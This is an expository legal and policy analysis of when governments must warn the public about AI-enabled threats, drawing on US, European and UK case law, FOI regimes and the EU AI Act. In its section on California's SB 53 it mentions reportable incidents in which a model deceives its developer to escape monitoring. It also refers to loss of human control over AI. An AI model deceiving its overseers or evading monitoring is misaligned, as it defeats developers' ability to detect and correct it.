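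The State Department decided to follow the same principle outside aviation. Under the "no double standard" policy in its *Consular Information Program, Messages for U.S. Citizens, and the No Double Standard* (2012), a department that warns official Americans abroad should generally give the same or similar information to private citizens who face the same danger. Officials assess whether a threat is credible, specific and "non-counterable", meaning that people cannot avoid it by taking appropriate measures. They may warn only one company if the threat is aimed at its employees, but the embassy issues a public message if the threat is aimed at Americans in general. Foreign governments cannot negotiate or censor these warnings. The manual acknowledges that no statute mandates the travel information programme, though it also suggests that diplomats tell annoyed host governments that US law requires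 them to share the information.

The policy prevents favouritism more reliably than it produces warnings, because an embassy can also treat everyone equally by telling nobody. Under the manual, diplomats who learn of a threat must share the information only with people who need to know until Washington has cleared a message, partly to avoid breaching the policy. They may warn without clearance only when immediate notice is critical and there is no time to ask.

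This rule has no counterpart for AI or cyber security. If the NSA tells operators of military networks how to deal with weakened encryption, no similar rule requires it to give banks or hospitals equally detailed advice. Under an AI version, any agency that tells its staff to stop using a product for safety reasons might also have to tell the product's other users, unless it can show that only government faces the danger.

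### Why courts rarely impose a duty

In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court largely ruled out constitutional claims by people who come to harm after officials keep quiet. Joshua DeShaney was four when his father beat him so severely that he suffered permanent brain damage. Social workers in Wisconsin had recorded signs of abuse for more than a year and left him in the home. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the county had not violated his right to due process. It reasoned that the Constitution restrains the state from harming people but does not oblige it to protect them from one another. The Court has also held that the Constitution contains no general right to government information.

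Exceptions include the state's duty to look after people it has locked up and, in many lower courts, claims against officials who created or worsened a danger. Falsely reassuring people may not be enough to support such a claim. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, workers at the World Trade Center site sued federal officials who had said that the air was safe to breathe. In *Lombardi v. Whitman* (2007), a federal appeals court in New York rejected the claim, reasoning that officials in an emergency had to balance competing public interests. By contrast, in *Guertin v. Michigan* (2019), another appeals court let Flint residents proceed against officials who had allegedly created the danger themselves by switching the city to corrosive water, and had then told people it was safe to drink.

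A government that learns of a dangerous AI model is usually in the same position as the Wisconsin social workers, who knew of a danger they had not created. A private company built the model, and a criminal would misuse it. A constitutional claim would be more plausible if a government agency had built or released the model itself.

The other route is a claim for damages under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence where a private person would be liable under local law. That condition is already hard to meet, because American law seldom requires a private person to warn a stranger about a danger posed by someone else. Therapists are the best-known exception. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must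 take reasonable steps to protect that person.

The discretionary function exception is a bigger obstacle. It bars claims over government decisions that involve policy judgement, even if the decision was bad. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court set out a two-step test. A judge first asks whether the employee had a choice. If a statute, regulation or policy specifically prescribed what to do, the employee had none, and the exception does not apply. Otherwise, the judge asks whether the choice was the kind that depends on social, economic or political considerations. If it was, the government is immune.

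*Allen v. United States* shows how far this protection reaches. Nearly 1,200 people who had lived downwind of the atmospheric nuclear tests in Nevada sued, alleging that fallout had caused cancers and that the Atomic Energy Commission had failed to warn them. Judge Bruce Jenkins, in Utah, tried 24 of the claims as test cases and in 1984 ruled for the plaintiffs in ten. He accepted that no court could penalise the decision to test bombs, because it was a matter of high policy. But once the tests were under way, he thought, warning people, measuring the fallout where they lived and teaching them simple precautions were matters of ordinary care, and officials had handled them negligently.

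In 1987 the federal appeals court in Denver reversed him. The judges held that Congress had left it to the Commission to decide how to protect the public during tests, including what to tell people. No statute or regulation had prescribed specific warnings that the staff failed to give. Whether officials had been negligent was irrelevant, because the exception also covers abuse of discretion. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In 1990 Congress apologised to the downwinders and set up a fund that gave them part of the compensation the courts had refused.

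*Allen* is a serious barrier to any lawsuit over a missing AI warning. An agency could almost always show that it had weighed policy considerations such as the risk of alarming people, helping attackers or exposing a source. Directive 191 would probably not help a plaintiff. Its language is mandatory, but officials must judge whether information is credible and whether a warning would endanger a source, and the directive disclaims any enforceable right.

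*Berkovitz* shows how Congress could write a stronger duty. If a statute required an agency to notify affected hospitals within seven days of confirming a specified kind of flaw, and allowed no waiver, an official who missed the deadline could not claim to have exercised discretion. Victims would still have to satisfy the other conditions of the 1946 Act unless Congress also gave them a right to sue. Legislators may not want such a rule, because it would sometimes force the agency to issue a warning that helps attackers.

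### What agencies must tell Congress and the public

Congress has given itself much stronger rights to information than it has given citizens. Under the National Security Act, intelligence agencies must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, including significant failures and important operations they expect to undertake. They must also supply the information the committees request, with due regard for protecting sensitive sources and methods. These duties would cover an intercepted message about a foreign state's plans for an AI weapon, but would not obviously cover a voluntary test of an American company's model at CAISI, because that is not an intelligence activity.

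The public gets a summary of worldwide threats because a law passed in December 2020 requires the Director of National Intelligence to send Congress an annual assessment in unclassified form. The director may put material in a classified annex only to protect sources and methods. The law sets a deadline but does not specify which threats the assessment must cover or in how much detail, so a director could comply with a paragraph on AI.

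Senate Resolution 400, which created the Senate Intelligence Committee in 1976, lets the committee try to release classified information over the government's objection. Committee members vote to disclose the information and notify the President, who has five days to object in writing and certify that the harm to the national interest outweighs the public interest in disclosure. If he objects, the committee may refer the dispute to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session and decides. Senators have preferred to negotiate. In 2014, for example, the committee sent the summary of its report on CIA torture to the White House for declassification rather than start this process. The House has a similar rule, which its intelligence committee invoked in 2018 to release a memo criticising FBI surveillance, but the President agreed to that release.

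The executive-branch rule that best fits an AI warning is the public-interest clause in Executive Order 13526, which governs classification. Release under this clause is discretionary, and the order gives nobody a right to challenge the outcome in court.

The order appears to have still been in force in May 2026, since the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) cites the public-interest clause as current. The bill would require intelligence agencies to notify Congress immediately whenever they use the clause and to include a copy of the released information. These notices would give legislators their first systematic count of disclosures under the clause, but they would not cover requests that officials turn down.

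Under FOIA, an agency does not have to release a record until somebody requests it. It must then release the record unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 1 protects properly classified information, and Exemption 3 protects information that another statute makes confidential. Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations, which would include many draft assessments of a model's dangers.

Exemption 4 may matter most for AI. It protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from a person or company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information can qualify if its owner customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether that assurance is always necessary. An AI company's internal safety results would normally qualify if the company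 gave them to CAISI under an agreement. A requester would have a better chance of getting results that CAISI produced by testing a model already on sale, because the government did not obtain those from anyone. Even then, the results would have to contain none of the developer's secrets and not be classified.

Congress can also order the release of information on a single subject. In 2019 it required an unclassified report on who was responsible for Khashoggi's murder, but the Director of National Intelligence did not publish one until February 2021, under a new president. In March 2023 it gave the director 90 days to declassify information on possible links between a laboratory in Wuhan and the origin of Covid-19, with redactions only for sources and methods. The director published a short report that June, and some legislators behind the law complained that it left out too much. These laws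 show that Congress can overcome an agency's reluctance when enough members care about the subject, but that it still depends on the agency to decide what counts as a source or method.

The Senate committee's 2026 bill has a title on AI, but none of its provisions would require an agency to tell the public about an AI threat. Its main proposal on sharing threat information is a three-year trial in which the NSA would pass intelligence to AI developers that supply the military or the intelligence agencies. The intelligence would concern foreign efforts to steal, sabotage or exploit American AI. The companies could not share it with outsiders without the NSA's permission, and FOIA would not apply to anything they told the government in return.

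There are good reasons for this arrangement, since developers can stop an intruder and will share more if their rivals cannot request the information. But it could leave a hospital that uses one of their models as the only party unaware of an attack on it, and the bill does not require anyone to tell the hospital once the danger has passed. Other provisions also keep information within government. Agencies would report their own planned uses of AI to Congress in classified form, and the NSA would have to examine whether the process for revealing software flaws can handle flaws in AI systems. Only one provision favours publication. It would let outside researchers test AI models at an NSA facility, which could restrict what they published only as far as necessary to protect classified or proprietary information.

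### Company reports in the hands of the states

With no general federal reporting law, states have begun to require AI companies to report dangers to state authorities. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. These incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that substantially increases the risk of catastrophe. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models.

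California's officials therefore learn things that few other governments have a right to know, but the law requires them to pass on little of it. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cyber security, public safety or national security. Incident reports, summaries of internal risks and employees' reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law. Officials may forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the same risks, but no provision requires them to warn the people in danger.

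Companies might hide problems if their reports could become public, and details of an unrepaired weakness could help attackers. These arguments for confidentiality are stronger for voluntary sharing than for a legal duty backed by fines. They also weaken with time, but California's exemption of the reports from public disclosure has no end date. A Californian who reads the annual report may learn that several models deceived their developers without learning whether she uses one of them. She can learn more from the documents companies must publish, including their safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model, but companies may redact these to protect trade secrets and security.

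New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers and issue annual reports. New York's general records law lets agencies withhold trade secrets whose release would harm a company's competitive position, as well as records whose release could endanger someone's life or safety. Illinois's SB 315 also has companies report to the state, and the Illinois public records law exempts confidential business information. A resident of either state who wants to read a particular company's report would therefore probably have to persuade an official or a judge that the exemptions do not cover all of it.

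## What European, British and treaty law requires

People in Europe have a stronger legal claim to protection from dangers their governments know about than Americans have under the US Constitution. The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 states, including the United Kingdom and every member of the European Union. Anyone who thinks a state has breached it can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg after trying the national courts.

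Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires the law to protect everyone's right to life. The European Court of Human Rights has concluded that a state must take reasonable steps to protect people as well as refrain from killing them, and it has drawn similar conclusions from Article 8, on private and family life. These duties to act, which lawyers call positive obligations, sometimes require a state to tell people that they are in danger. The Human Rights Act 1998 lets people rely on both articles in British courts.

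### Threats from criminals

The test for threats from criminals comes from *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998). A London schoolteacher, Paul Paget-Lewis, became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. Over about a year, the police heard about the obsession and about vandalism at the family's home. In March 1988 Paget-Lewis shot and wounded the boy and killed his father. The Court held that a state breaches Article 2 if its officials knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person's life and failed to take reasonable steps to avoid it. The Court also said that this duty must not place an impossible burden on the police.

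The family lost on this point by seventeen votes to three. They had shown a series of missed opportunities, but the Court found no decisive stage at which the police should have known that Paget-Lewis was a real and immediate danger to their lives.

In a 2002 judgment quoted in Deka Chambers' *Failure to remove claims* (2022), the English judge Lord Phillips described the risk in *Osman* as "very high". The UK Supreme Court later took a less demanding view in *Rabone v Pennine Care* (2012), where a hospital had let a suicidal patient go home for the weekend. An expert put her risk of suicide over that period at between 5 and 20 per cent, and the judges accepted this as a real and immediate risk. Briggs (2022), in *When Are States (Not) Obliged to Save Citizens’ Lives?*, found a persistent inconsistency in how judges in Strasbourg and Britain interpret the duty, and argued that a "restrictive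 triage" undermines it.

A group of people can qualify for protection even if officials do not know their names. In September 2004, terrorists seized a school in Beslan, in southern Russia, and more than 330 people died. The Court ruled in *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017) that the authorities had known at least several days in advance that an attack on a school in the area was likely around the first day of term. They had not stopped the attackers, strengthened security at the school or warned the people attending the opening ceremony. This is probably the Court's most useful precedent for someone arguing that an intelligence service should have disclosed what it knew, because the officials' knowledge came from intelligence and the judges expected them to warn the public, among other steps.

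### People exposed to nuclear tests

On 9 June 1998 the Court decided two cases about Britain's nuclear tests at Christmas Island, in the Pacific, four decades earlier. The applicant in *L.C.B. v. the United Kingdom* was born in 1966 and developed leukaemia at about age four. Her father, an air force catering assistant, had been present at four explosions and helped to clean up afterwards. She argued that officials should have warned her parents, because doctors could then have found the disease earlier.

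The Court held that officials had to volunteer a warning only if it had appeared likely at the time that her father's exposure might create a real risk to her health. It judged the officials by the information available between January 1966, when Britain accepted its jurisdiction over such complaints, and the diagnosis in October 1970. Radiation measurements from the island had given officials reason to believe that her father was safe. Even in 1993, a British judge who had heard more than thirty experts was not persuaded that a father's exposure causes leukaemia in his children. The Court therefore found no breach. It added that if officials had had reason to think she was in danger of a life-threatening disease, they might have had to tell her parents even if the information would not have helped her. This remark did not decide the case, but it suggests that people may have a right to know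 about a danger even when they can do nothing about it.

In *McGinley and Egan v United Kingdom* (1998), two veterans of Britain's nuclear tests wanted records that would show whether they had been in danger. One had been about 25 miles from five explosions, and the other on a ship about 60 miles from one. Nobody had measured the dose either man received. The Court held that when a government engages in hazardous activities that might have hidden effects on health, Article 8 requires it to give the people involved an effective and accessible way to ask for the relevant information. This duty applied because the government had run the tests and left the veterans uncertain about the danger. They did not have to prove that officials knew they had been harmed.

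They still lost, by five votes to four, because neither had used a pension tribunal's procedure for requesting documents. Three of the dissenting judges thought the men had a right to the information "without having to ask". The fourth objected that the procedure was available for only six weeks and only to people claiming a pension. A former soldier who had taken part in gas tests at Porton Down, Britain's chemical weapons laboratory, had more success in *Roche v. the United Kingdom* (2005). He had spent years asking for his records, and the Court found that he should not have had to litigate to get them.

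### Factories, rubbish tips and mudslides

In *Guerra and Others v. Italy* (1998), forty residents of Manfredonia complained that nobody had told them about the dangers of a chemical factory about a kilometre away. An accident there in 1976 had put 150 people in hospital with arsenic poisoning. The residents first relied on Article 10, which protects the freedom to receive information. The Court held that Article 10 stops a government from blocking information that others are willing to share, but does not oblige it to collect and spread information on its own initiative. (The Court has since recognised a limited right under Article 10 for journalists and campaigners to obtain information that officials already hold.) However, the Court found a breach of Article 8, because the residents had waited until the factory stopped making fertiliser in 1994 for information they needed to assess the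 risk. As the Court later explained, nobody disputed that the residents were in danger or that the authorities held information that would have helped them avoid it.

Officials in Istanbul had an even clearer warning. In May 1991, experts reported that methane could explode at a municipal rubbish tip fifty metres from slum housing. The four district and city councils involved received the report that month, and the Prime Minister's Environment Office urged them to fix the problems. Three of the councils asked a court to set the report aside. In April 1993 the methane exploded, and the refuse buried about ten homes and killed 39 people. The local district council then told the press that it had known about the danger and had been expecting the accident.

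In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), brought by a man who had lost nine relatives, the Court unanimously found a breach of Article 2. It did not matter that the houses were illegal, since the authorities had tolerated them for years. The Court emphasised the public's right to information in such cases and noted that nobody had told the residents about the risk, but said a warning would not have been enough without practical measures to make them safe.

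In *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), the Court applied the duty to a natural hazard. Mudslides regularly hit the town of Tyrnauz in the Caucasus, and one in 1999 had damaged the dam that protected it. A state research institute asked officials to repair the dam and set up observation posts that could warn residents, but they did neither. In July 2000, residents who had fled a first mudslide went home because no warning was in force, and a larger one struck. At least eight people died. The Court allows governments more leeway over natural disasters than over dangerous activities that people control. It still found that the failure to prepare and warn breached Article 2, because this hazard was clearly identifiable and recurred in the same place.

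A government may also have to ensure that companies tell people about a danger. In *Vilnes and Others v. Norway* (2013), former North Sea divers said that returning to the surface too quickly had damaged their health. Diving companies treated their ascent timetables as business secrets, and some timetables were faster than others. The Court held that Norway had breached Article 8 by failing to ensure that divers received essential information about the risks. The ruling could support an argument that a regulator should not let an AI company keep a safety problem secret from its users.

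The Court stated the duty most broadly in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025). For decades, criminal groups and businesses had dumped, buried and burned hazardous waste around Naples and Caserta, an area home to about 2.9 million people. The authorities knew about the dumping from at least the early 1990s, and a parliamentary commission reported rising cancer rates in 1996. In 1997 an informer described the practice to another commission, but his statements remained a state secret until 2013. Two years earlier, the US Navy had begun telling its personnel in the area to take precautions.

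The Court did not require proof that the pollution had caused any particular applicant's illness, though Italy argued that there was none. It was enough that the applicants had lived for a considerable time in places the state itself recognised as polluted, and that the risk to life was "sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable". The authorities could not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse when they had failed to do the research that might have reduced it. They also had a duty to give residents timely information. Publishing separate studies did not meet it, because the scale of the danger called for a communication strategy that people could understand. The Court gave Italy two years from the date the judgment became final to make general improvements, including a public information platform.

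### Applying these tests to an AI threat

In the earlier example of a gang planning to shut down a named hospital's ventilators, officials know of an immediate threat to an identifiable group of patients. Under *Osman* and the Beslan ruling, the government would have to act, and warning the hospital is the obvious first step. The government would not have to tell the public if the hospital and the police could stop the attack, because the Court generally lets a state choose how to protect people.

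The law is less clear in the other hospital example, where an institute finds that a model can break into the network but knows of no planned attack. The government could argue that there is no immediate risk to anyone. A patient's lawyer could answer that nobody in Istanbul knew when the methane would explode, and that people were in danger as soon as gas accumulated near their homes. The comparison is imperfect because methane can explode without anyone intending it, so a court would probably want some evidence that criminals were likely to use the model this way. Such evidence may be easy to find, because ransomware gangs already attack hospitals. If the court sided with the patient, the institute might have to tell hospitals and the developer, but it would probably have fulfilled its duty once they had fixed the problem.

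A forecast that AI may escape human control would almost certainly fail the test. In 2025 the Court summarised its case law as requiring a genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat that is close in place and time. Nobody can yet say whom a loss of control would harm, or when. It would also be hard to find someone entitled to bring the case. In 2024 the Court allowed an association to sue Switzerland over climate change on behalf of people at risk, but the judges in the Italian case confined that exception to climate change and turned away the environmental groups that had joined the residents.

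The Italian ruling could still affect how governments prepare. A state that knows of a general danger has to investigate it, so a government that has warned businesses about AI-enabled attacks could not easily justify refusing to study them. But any obligation to warn would depend on what the government found.

National security weakens the duty without removing it. Article 8 allows a state to limit the right to private life for reasons of national security. Article 2 has no such exception, but it requires only reasonable steps, and a court could accept that a step was unreasonable because it would expose an informant. In *McGinley and Egan* the government conceded that it had no pressing security reason to withhold the radiation records. In the Italian case the Court accepted that secrecy may serve a strong public interest, but criticised the "overall duration and all-encompassing nature"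 of the secrecy about the informer's evidence. An agency could therefore defend withholding its sources, and perhaps the details of an attack, much more easily than telling people nothing for sixteen years.

These rulings give officials less protection than the US immunity for policy decisions. European judges respect a government's choice of priorities, but still ask whether it acted diligently and in good time. The duty is hard to enforce before a disaster, because people rarely know that an agency has failed to warn them. Afterwards, they need evidence of what officials knew. The applicants in the Italian and Turkish cases could rely on reports by official inquiries and experts, but the equivalent report on an AI-enabled attack might be secret.

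### Environmental emergencies

The Aarhus Convention of 1998 is a treaty on public access to environmental information. The United Kingdom and the European Union are parties, but the United States is not. Article 5(1)(c) applies to "any imminent threat to human health or the environment", whether its cause is human or natural. A public authority that holds information that could help people prevent or reduce the harm must release it immediately to those who may be affected, without waiting for a request. ClientEarth, an environmental law group, relied on this provision in the Naples case and argued that governments must collect such information as well as release it.

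An AI-caused emergency could fall under Article 5 if it threatened people through their environment. If an AI agent disabled the safety controls at a chemical plant, officials would have to give people nearby the information they needed to protect themselves. The same duty would apply if criminals used AI to contaminate drinking water. Both emergencies would be covered even if software was the immediate cause, because building and running an AI system are human activities. An engineered virus is a less certain case. The provision's wording covers threats to human health, but a government might reply that the treaty concerns the environment. That objection would be stronger for a cyber attack on hospital records, and stronger still for a bank fraud that endangers nobody's health.

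The provision also covers only imminent threats, so a long-range forecast would not qualify. Article 5 lets a government withhold environmental information if releasing it would harm national defence or public security, although officials must interpret that exception narrowly and consider the public interest. People in Britain usually cannot enforce a treaty directly in court, but they can request environmental information under regulations made in 2004. Those regulations do not exclude information merely because it came from an intelligence agency, though a minister can certify that national security requires officials to withhold it.

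The Tshwane Principles of 2013 would go further. Twenty-two organisations and academic centres drafted them, under the full title Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information, after consulting more than 500 experts from over 70 countries. Principle 10 adapts the Aarhus rule to any actual or imminent threat to public health, public safety or the environment, including one caused by a private company. It covers information that would help people understand the threat as well as information that would help them avoid harm, so it gives some weight to the self-government argument for disclosure.

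The Tshwane Principles allow a government to keep some information secret, including intelligence sources and methods and current defence plans. But the government must show that disclosure would cause harm, and no agency should be wholly exempt from requests. The principles do not bind any state, though the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, the organisation that drew up the European Convention on Human Rights, endorsed them in 2013. A campaigner can use them to criticise a law but cannot win a case on them alone.

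### Freedom of information in Britain

British law departs from the Tshwane standard by almost completely exempting Britain's security agencies. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone request information from a public authority, which normally has 20 working days to reply. GCHQ is not a public authority under the Act, and the NCSC is part of GCHQ, so nobody can use the Act to demand the NCSC's assessments of AI threats.

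Section 23 extends this protection to information held by other public bodies if it came from, or relates to, GCHQ or another listed security body. The exemption is absolute, so officials need not consider whether disclosure would serve the public interest. They can often refuse even to confirm that they have the information. The NCSC can still publish information voluntarily. The Intelligence Services Act 1994, as amended, allows GCHQ to advise the general public on protecting information when it considers this appropriate, but does not require it to.

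AISI is in a different position as long as it belongs to an ordinary ministry, because people can request its files from that ministry. To withhold an AISI test result on national security grounds under section 24, officials must show that withholding it is necessary and weigh the public interest in releasing it. They must also weigh the public interest if they argue that disclosure would damage a company's commercial interests, harm relations with another country or help criminals. If they refuse, the requester can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal.

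A company's own safety data has stronger protection. Under section 41, AISI may withhold information it received in confidence if the company could sue over its release. Like the US exemption for commercial information, this exemption is less likely to cover AISI's own tests of a model already on sale. A separate exemption for unfinished research could also delay publication, subject to a public interest test.

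AISI's advantage over the security agencies is smaller than it looks because it works with the NCSC on cyber tests, and an NCSC expert's contribution could bring part of the resulting report within section 23. A requester might therefore be able to argue that the public interest favours disclosing a finding AISI reached alone, but not the same finding if the NCSC supplied it. Parliament could also exclude AISI from the Freedom of Information Act altogether if it became a separate body, as it did for ARIA, a government agency that funds high-risk research, when it created that agency in 2022.

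### Who must warn the British public

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is the nearest thing in British law to a general duty to warn. It requires certain emergency bodies to maintain arrangements to warn, inform and advise the public when an emergency is likely or has occurred. They must also publish their risk assessments and plans where this would help prevent an emergency or reduce its effects. Regulations under the Act direct them to avoid alarming people unnecessarily.

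The definition of an emergency easily covers a serious AI-enabled attack. It includes events that threaten serious damage to human welfare by causing death or injury, or by disrupting communications, transport, health services, or supplies of food, water, energy or money. It also includes serious environmental damage and terrorism that threatens national security. The cause does not have to be human or intentional.

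However, the duty applies to the bodies that respond to an emergency, such as councils, police forces, fire services, hospitals and the Environment Agency. Utilities and transport companies have lesser duties, mainly to cooperate and share information. The Act does not place the duty to warn on GCHQ, MI5 or AISI. A council can therefore be well prepared to warn residents but have no access to the intelligence showing that a warning is needed.

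If the NCSC told a hospital trust that an attack was likely, the trust would have to consider whether to warn patients under its emergency arrangements. The Civil Contingencies Act does not require the NCSC to tell the trust, though the Human Rights Act might if lives were at immediate risk. The Civil Contingencies Act lets ministers and emergency bodies take a responder to the High Court for failing in its duties, but gives no such right to members of the public. Parliament could require the security agencies and AISI to notify the relevant emergency body when they conclude that an emergency is likely.

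### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives regulators much of the information that a British council would lack, but it does not require them to share most of it with the public. The Act excludes AI systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes.

Companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice that accompanies these rules have two days to make a first report of a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cyber security breach such as the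 theft of a model, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used to control critical infrastructure or select job applicants. Once these rules take effect, providers must report serious incidents to a national regulator, usually within fifteen days, and the regulator must immediately notify the Commission. Neither set of rules requires companies to report every alarming discovery. If a company finds in a test that its model can break into hospital computer networks, it may have to address the risk and describe it in its safety documents, but it has no serious incident to report until the model causes harm.

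Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and national regulators to keep information they obtain under the Act confidential. They must protect trade secrets, source code, investigations, and public and national security. But the article preserves their existing rights and obligations to exchange information and issue warnings, so it does not forbid every public warning about a dangerous product. Under general EU product safety law, a regulator can publish a warning itself or order a company to alert users. For a general-purpose model, the Commission can require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

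The Commission must publish and update a list of the general-purpose models that it considers to pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. It must also maintain a mostly public database of high-risk systems. It has no general duty to publish incident reports or to tell people that a model they use has caused an incident. Under the EU's main cyber security law, the NIS2 Directive of 2022, authorities may, but need not, inform the public about a significant cyber incident, or require the affected organisation to do so, when public awareness is needed to prevent or deal with it.

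Anyone living in the EU can request the Commission's documents under a 2001 regulation. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security, whatever the benefit to the public. If disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, it must refuse unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A person injured in an incident would have a reasonable argument for seeing the developer's report, but would first have to know that the incident involved AI.

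## Why agencies withhold, and how they disclose in part

The law rarely forces an intelligence agency to warn the public, so officials usually decide for themselves. Some reasons to withhold information concern how the agency learned it, and others concern what attackers, companies or the public would do with it. An official who can say which reason applies can often release part of the information safely.

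### Sources and methods

Suppose six members of a gang discuss an attack and a minister describes the discussion on television. The gang now knows that it has an informant or a tapped phone, and it has only six people to suspect. The agency may lose the informant and everything he would have told it later. Other potential informants will see what happened to him and may be less willing to come forward.

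The US Supreme Court applied this argument broadly in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), a case about MKULTRA, a CIA project that paid universities and others to research brainwashing and interrogation between 1953 and 1966. Requesters wanted the names of the researchers and their institutions. A lower court would have protected only researchers whose help the CIA could not have obtained without promising confidentiality. The justices protected all the researchers, reasoning that a judge who decided years later that a promise had been unnecessary could do the agency "devastating" harm. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the agency would be "virtually impotent" without such protection, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Justices Give CIA Sweeping Secrecy Powers*. Two justices agreed with the result but thought the Court had gone too far.

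The need to protect a source does not justify withholding everything the source revealed. Officials can sometimes find the same fact in a commercial satellite photograph and publish that instead. With AI, they can often test a model that anyone can buy. Such a test involves no informant, and outsiders can repeat it. Protecting sources is therefore a much weaker reason for secrecy about a capability finding than about a terrorist plot, though it is just as strong when an agency has a spy inside a foreign laboratory. Testers also have reason to protect their methods, because if their questions leaked, a developer could train a model on the answers, and its later scores would be a poor measure of its abilities.

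### Harmless fragments

Officials sometimes withhold a fact that would reveal nothing on its own, because an enemy could combine it with other facts. Lawyers call this the mosaic theory. The American appeals judge Williams recounted that in 1982 the director of the FBI described an experiment, "Operation Mosaic", that tested this danger using innocuous-looking material released under the Freedom of Information Act.

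*Section 24*, guidance from Britain's information regulator, the ICO, gives a recent example. Someone asked the House of Commons about lost and stolen IT equipment. Officials released some information but withheld the names of IT systems and details of individual devices. They argued that attackers could use these to write convincing phishing messages or exploit known flaws. The regulator agreed, partly because hackers had targeted Parliament before.

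Even the legal ground for a refusal can give away a piece of sensitive information. If British officials cite the exemption for security agencies, they reveal that an agency was involved. In 2021 the Upper Tribunal allowed them to conceal which national security exemption they rely on.

The mosaic theory has no natural limit, because any fact might be a piece of something larger. In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) accepted that small facts can become significant in combination, but pointed out that governments usually offer the theory as an argument for secrecy rather than as a description. According to Defense Media Network, Charles Davis, a journalism scholar at the University of Missouri, found that secrecy claims based on the theory are often too broad. The Commons' claim was better than most because officials named the attack they feared and released information that would not assist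 it.

An outsider can learn little about how testers work from one AI test score, but a long series of scores on the same test might reveal which attacks the testers can detect and which they have not thought of. AI has also made it easier to combine such pieces of information, since a model can read thousands of documents in an afternoon. The mosaic argument is therefore somewhat stronger, but officials should still have to say which facts they fear an attacker would combine and what the attacker would learn.

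### Secrets that belong to allies

Originator control can stop a government from publishing something harmless. An example is the British court case of Binyam Mohamed, an Ethiopian who had lived in Britain and whom the United States held at Guantánamo Bay. A High Court judgment of August 2008 included seven short paragraphs about what American officials had told the British of his treatment in custody. The Foreign Secretary wanted them removed. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Torture, Executive Accountability and the Rule of Law* explains that he feared the United States would share less intelligence if Britain revealed what it had been told in confidence. He did not claim that the words themselves would harm anyone.

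All three appeal judges ordered publication, according to the Court of Appeal's *Summary of the judgments given on 10 February 2010* (2010). The UK Human Rights Blog's *Mutual confidentiality between intelligence services trumped by open justice requirements* (2010) described them as largely unimpressed by the government's argument. By the time of the ruling, an American court had publicly accepted Mohamed's account, so little of the information was still secret.

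In *Judgment undermines intelligence co-operation*, Clarke defended the government's position, writing that partners share little of real value unless they can rely on tight control. LexBlog's *The dangers of closed proceedings* (2013) quotes the Foreign Office's warning, in a later case, of "a further reduction in the flow of intelligence" if it had to release more documents. "Further" implies that the Americans had already cut back, but outsiders could not check this. Parliament sided with the agencies in 2013 and barred courts from ordering the disclosure of intelligence in claims like Mohamed's.

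Under originator control, a government can still ask an ally for permission to disclose, and the ally will often agree to a version that omits the sensitive parts. AI is still likely to make the problem worse for Britain, because most of the leading developers are American and AISI works closely with its US counterpart. If the model is on sale, AISI can test it independently and publish the result, but an ally that supplied the original tip might object because AISI would not otherwise have known where to look.

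### Teaching attackers

Secrecy is easier to defend for AI than for terrorism, mainly because exposing an AI threat does not stop it. When police expose a plot to bomb a station, the plot usually fails because the plotters know they are being watched. But a model remains just as capable after a government reveals what it can do, and thousands of people can try to use that capability the same day.

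In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) distinguished several forms of the danger. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a skilled person can work out. Sometimes learning that something is possible is enough, as with the atomic bomb. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something already public. There are countless ways to do harm, so an attacker who hears which one worries the experts can stop searching.

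In the earlier example of an institute whose test model broke into a copy of a hospital network, publishing the prompts would be a data hazard. Describing the stages of the attack would be an idea hazard, and naming the model would be an attention hazard. If the institute withheld only the prompts, it would avoid the data hazard but still create the other two.

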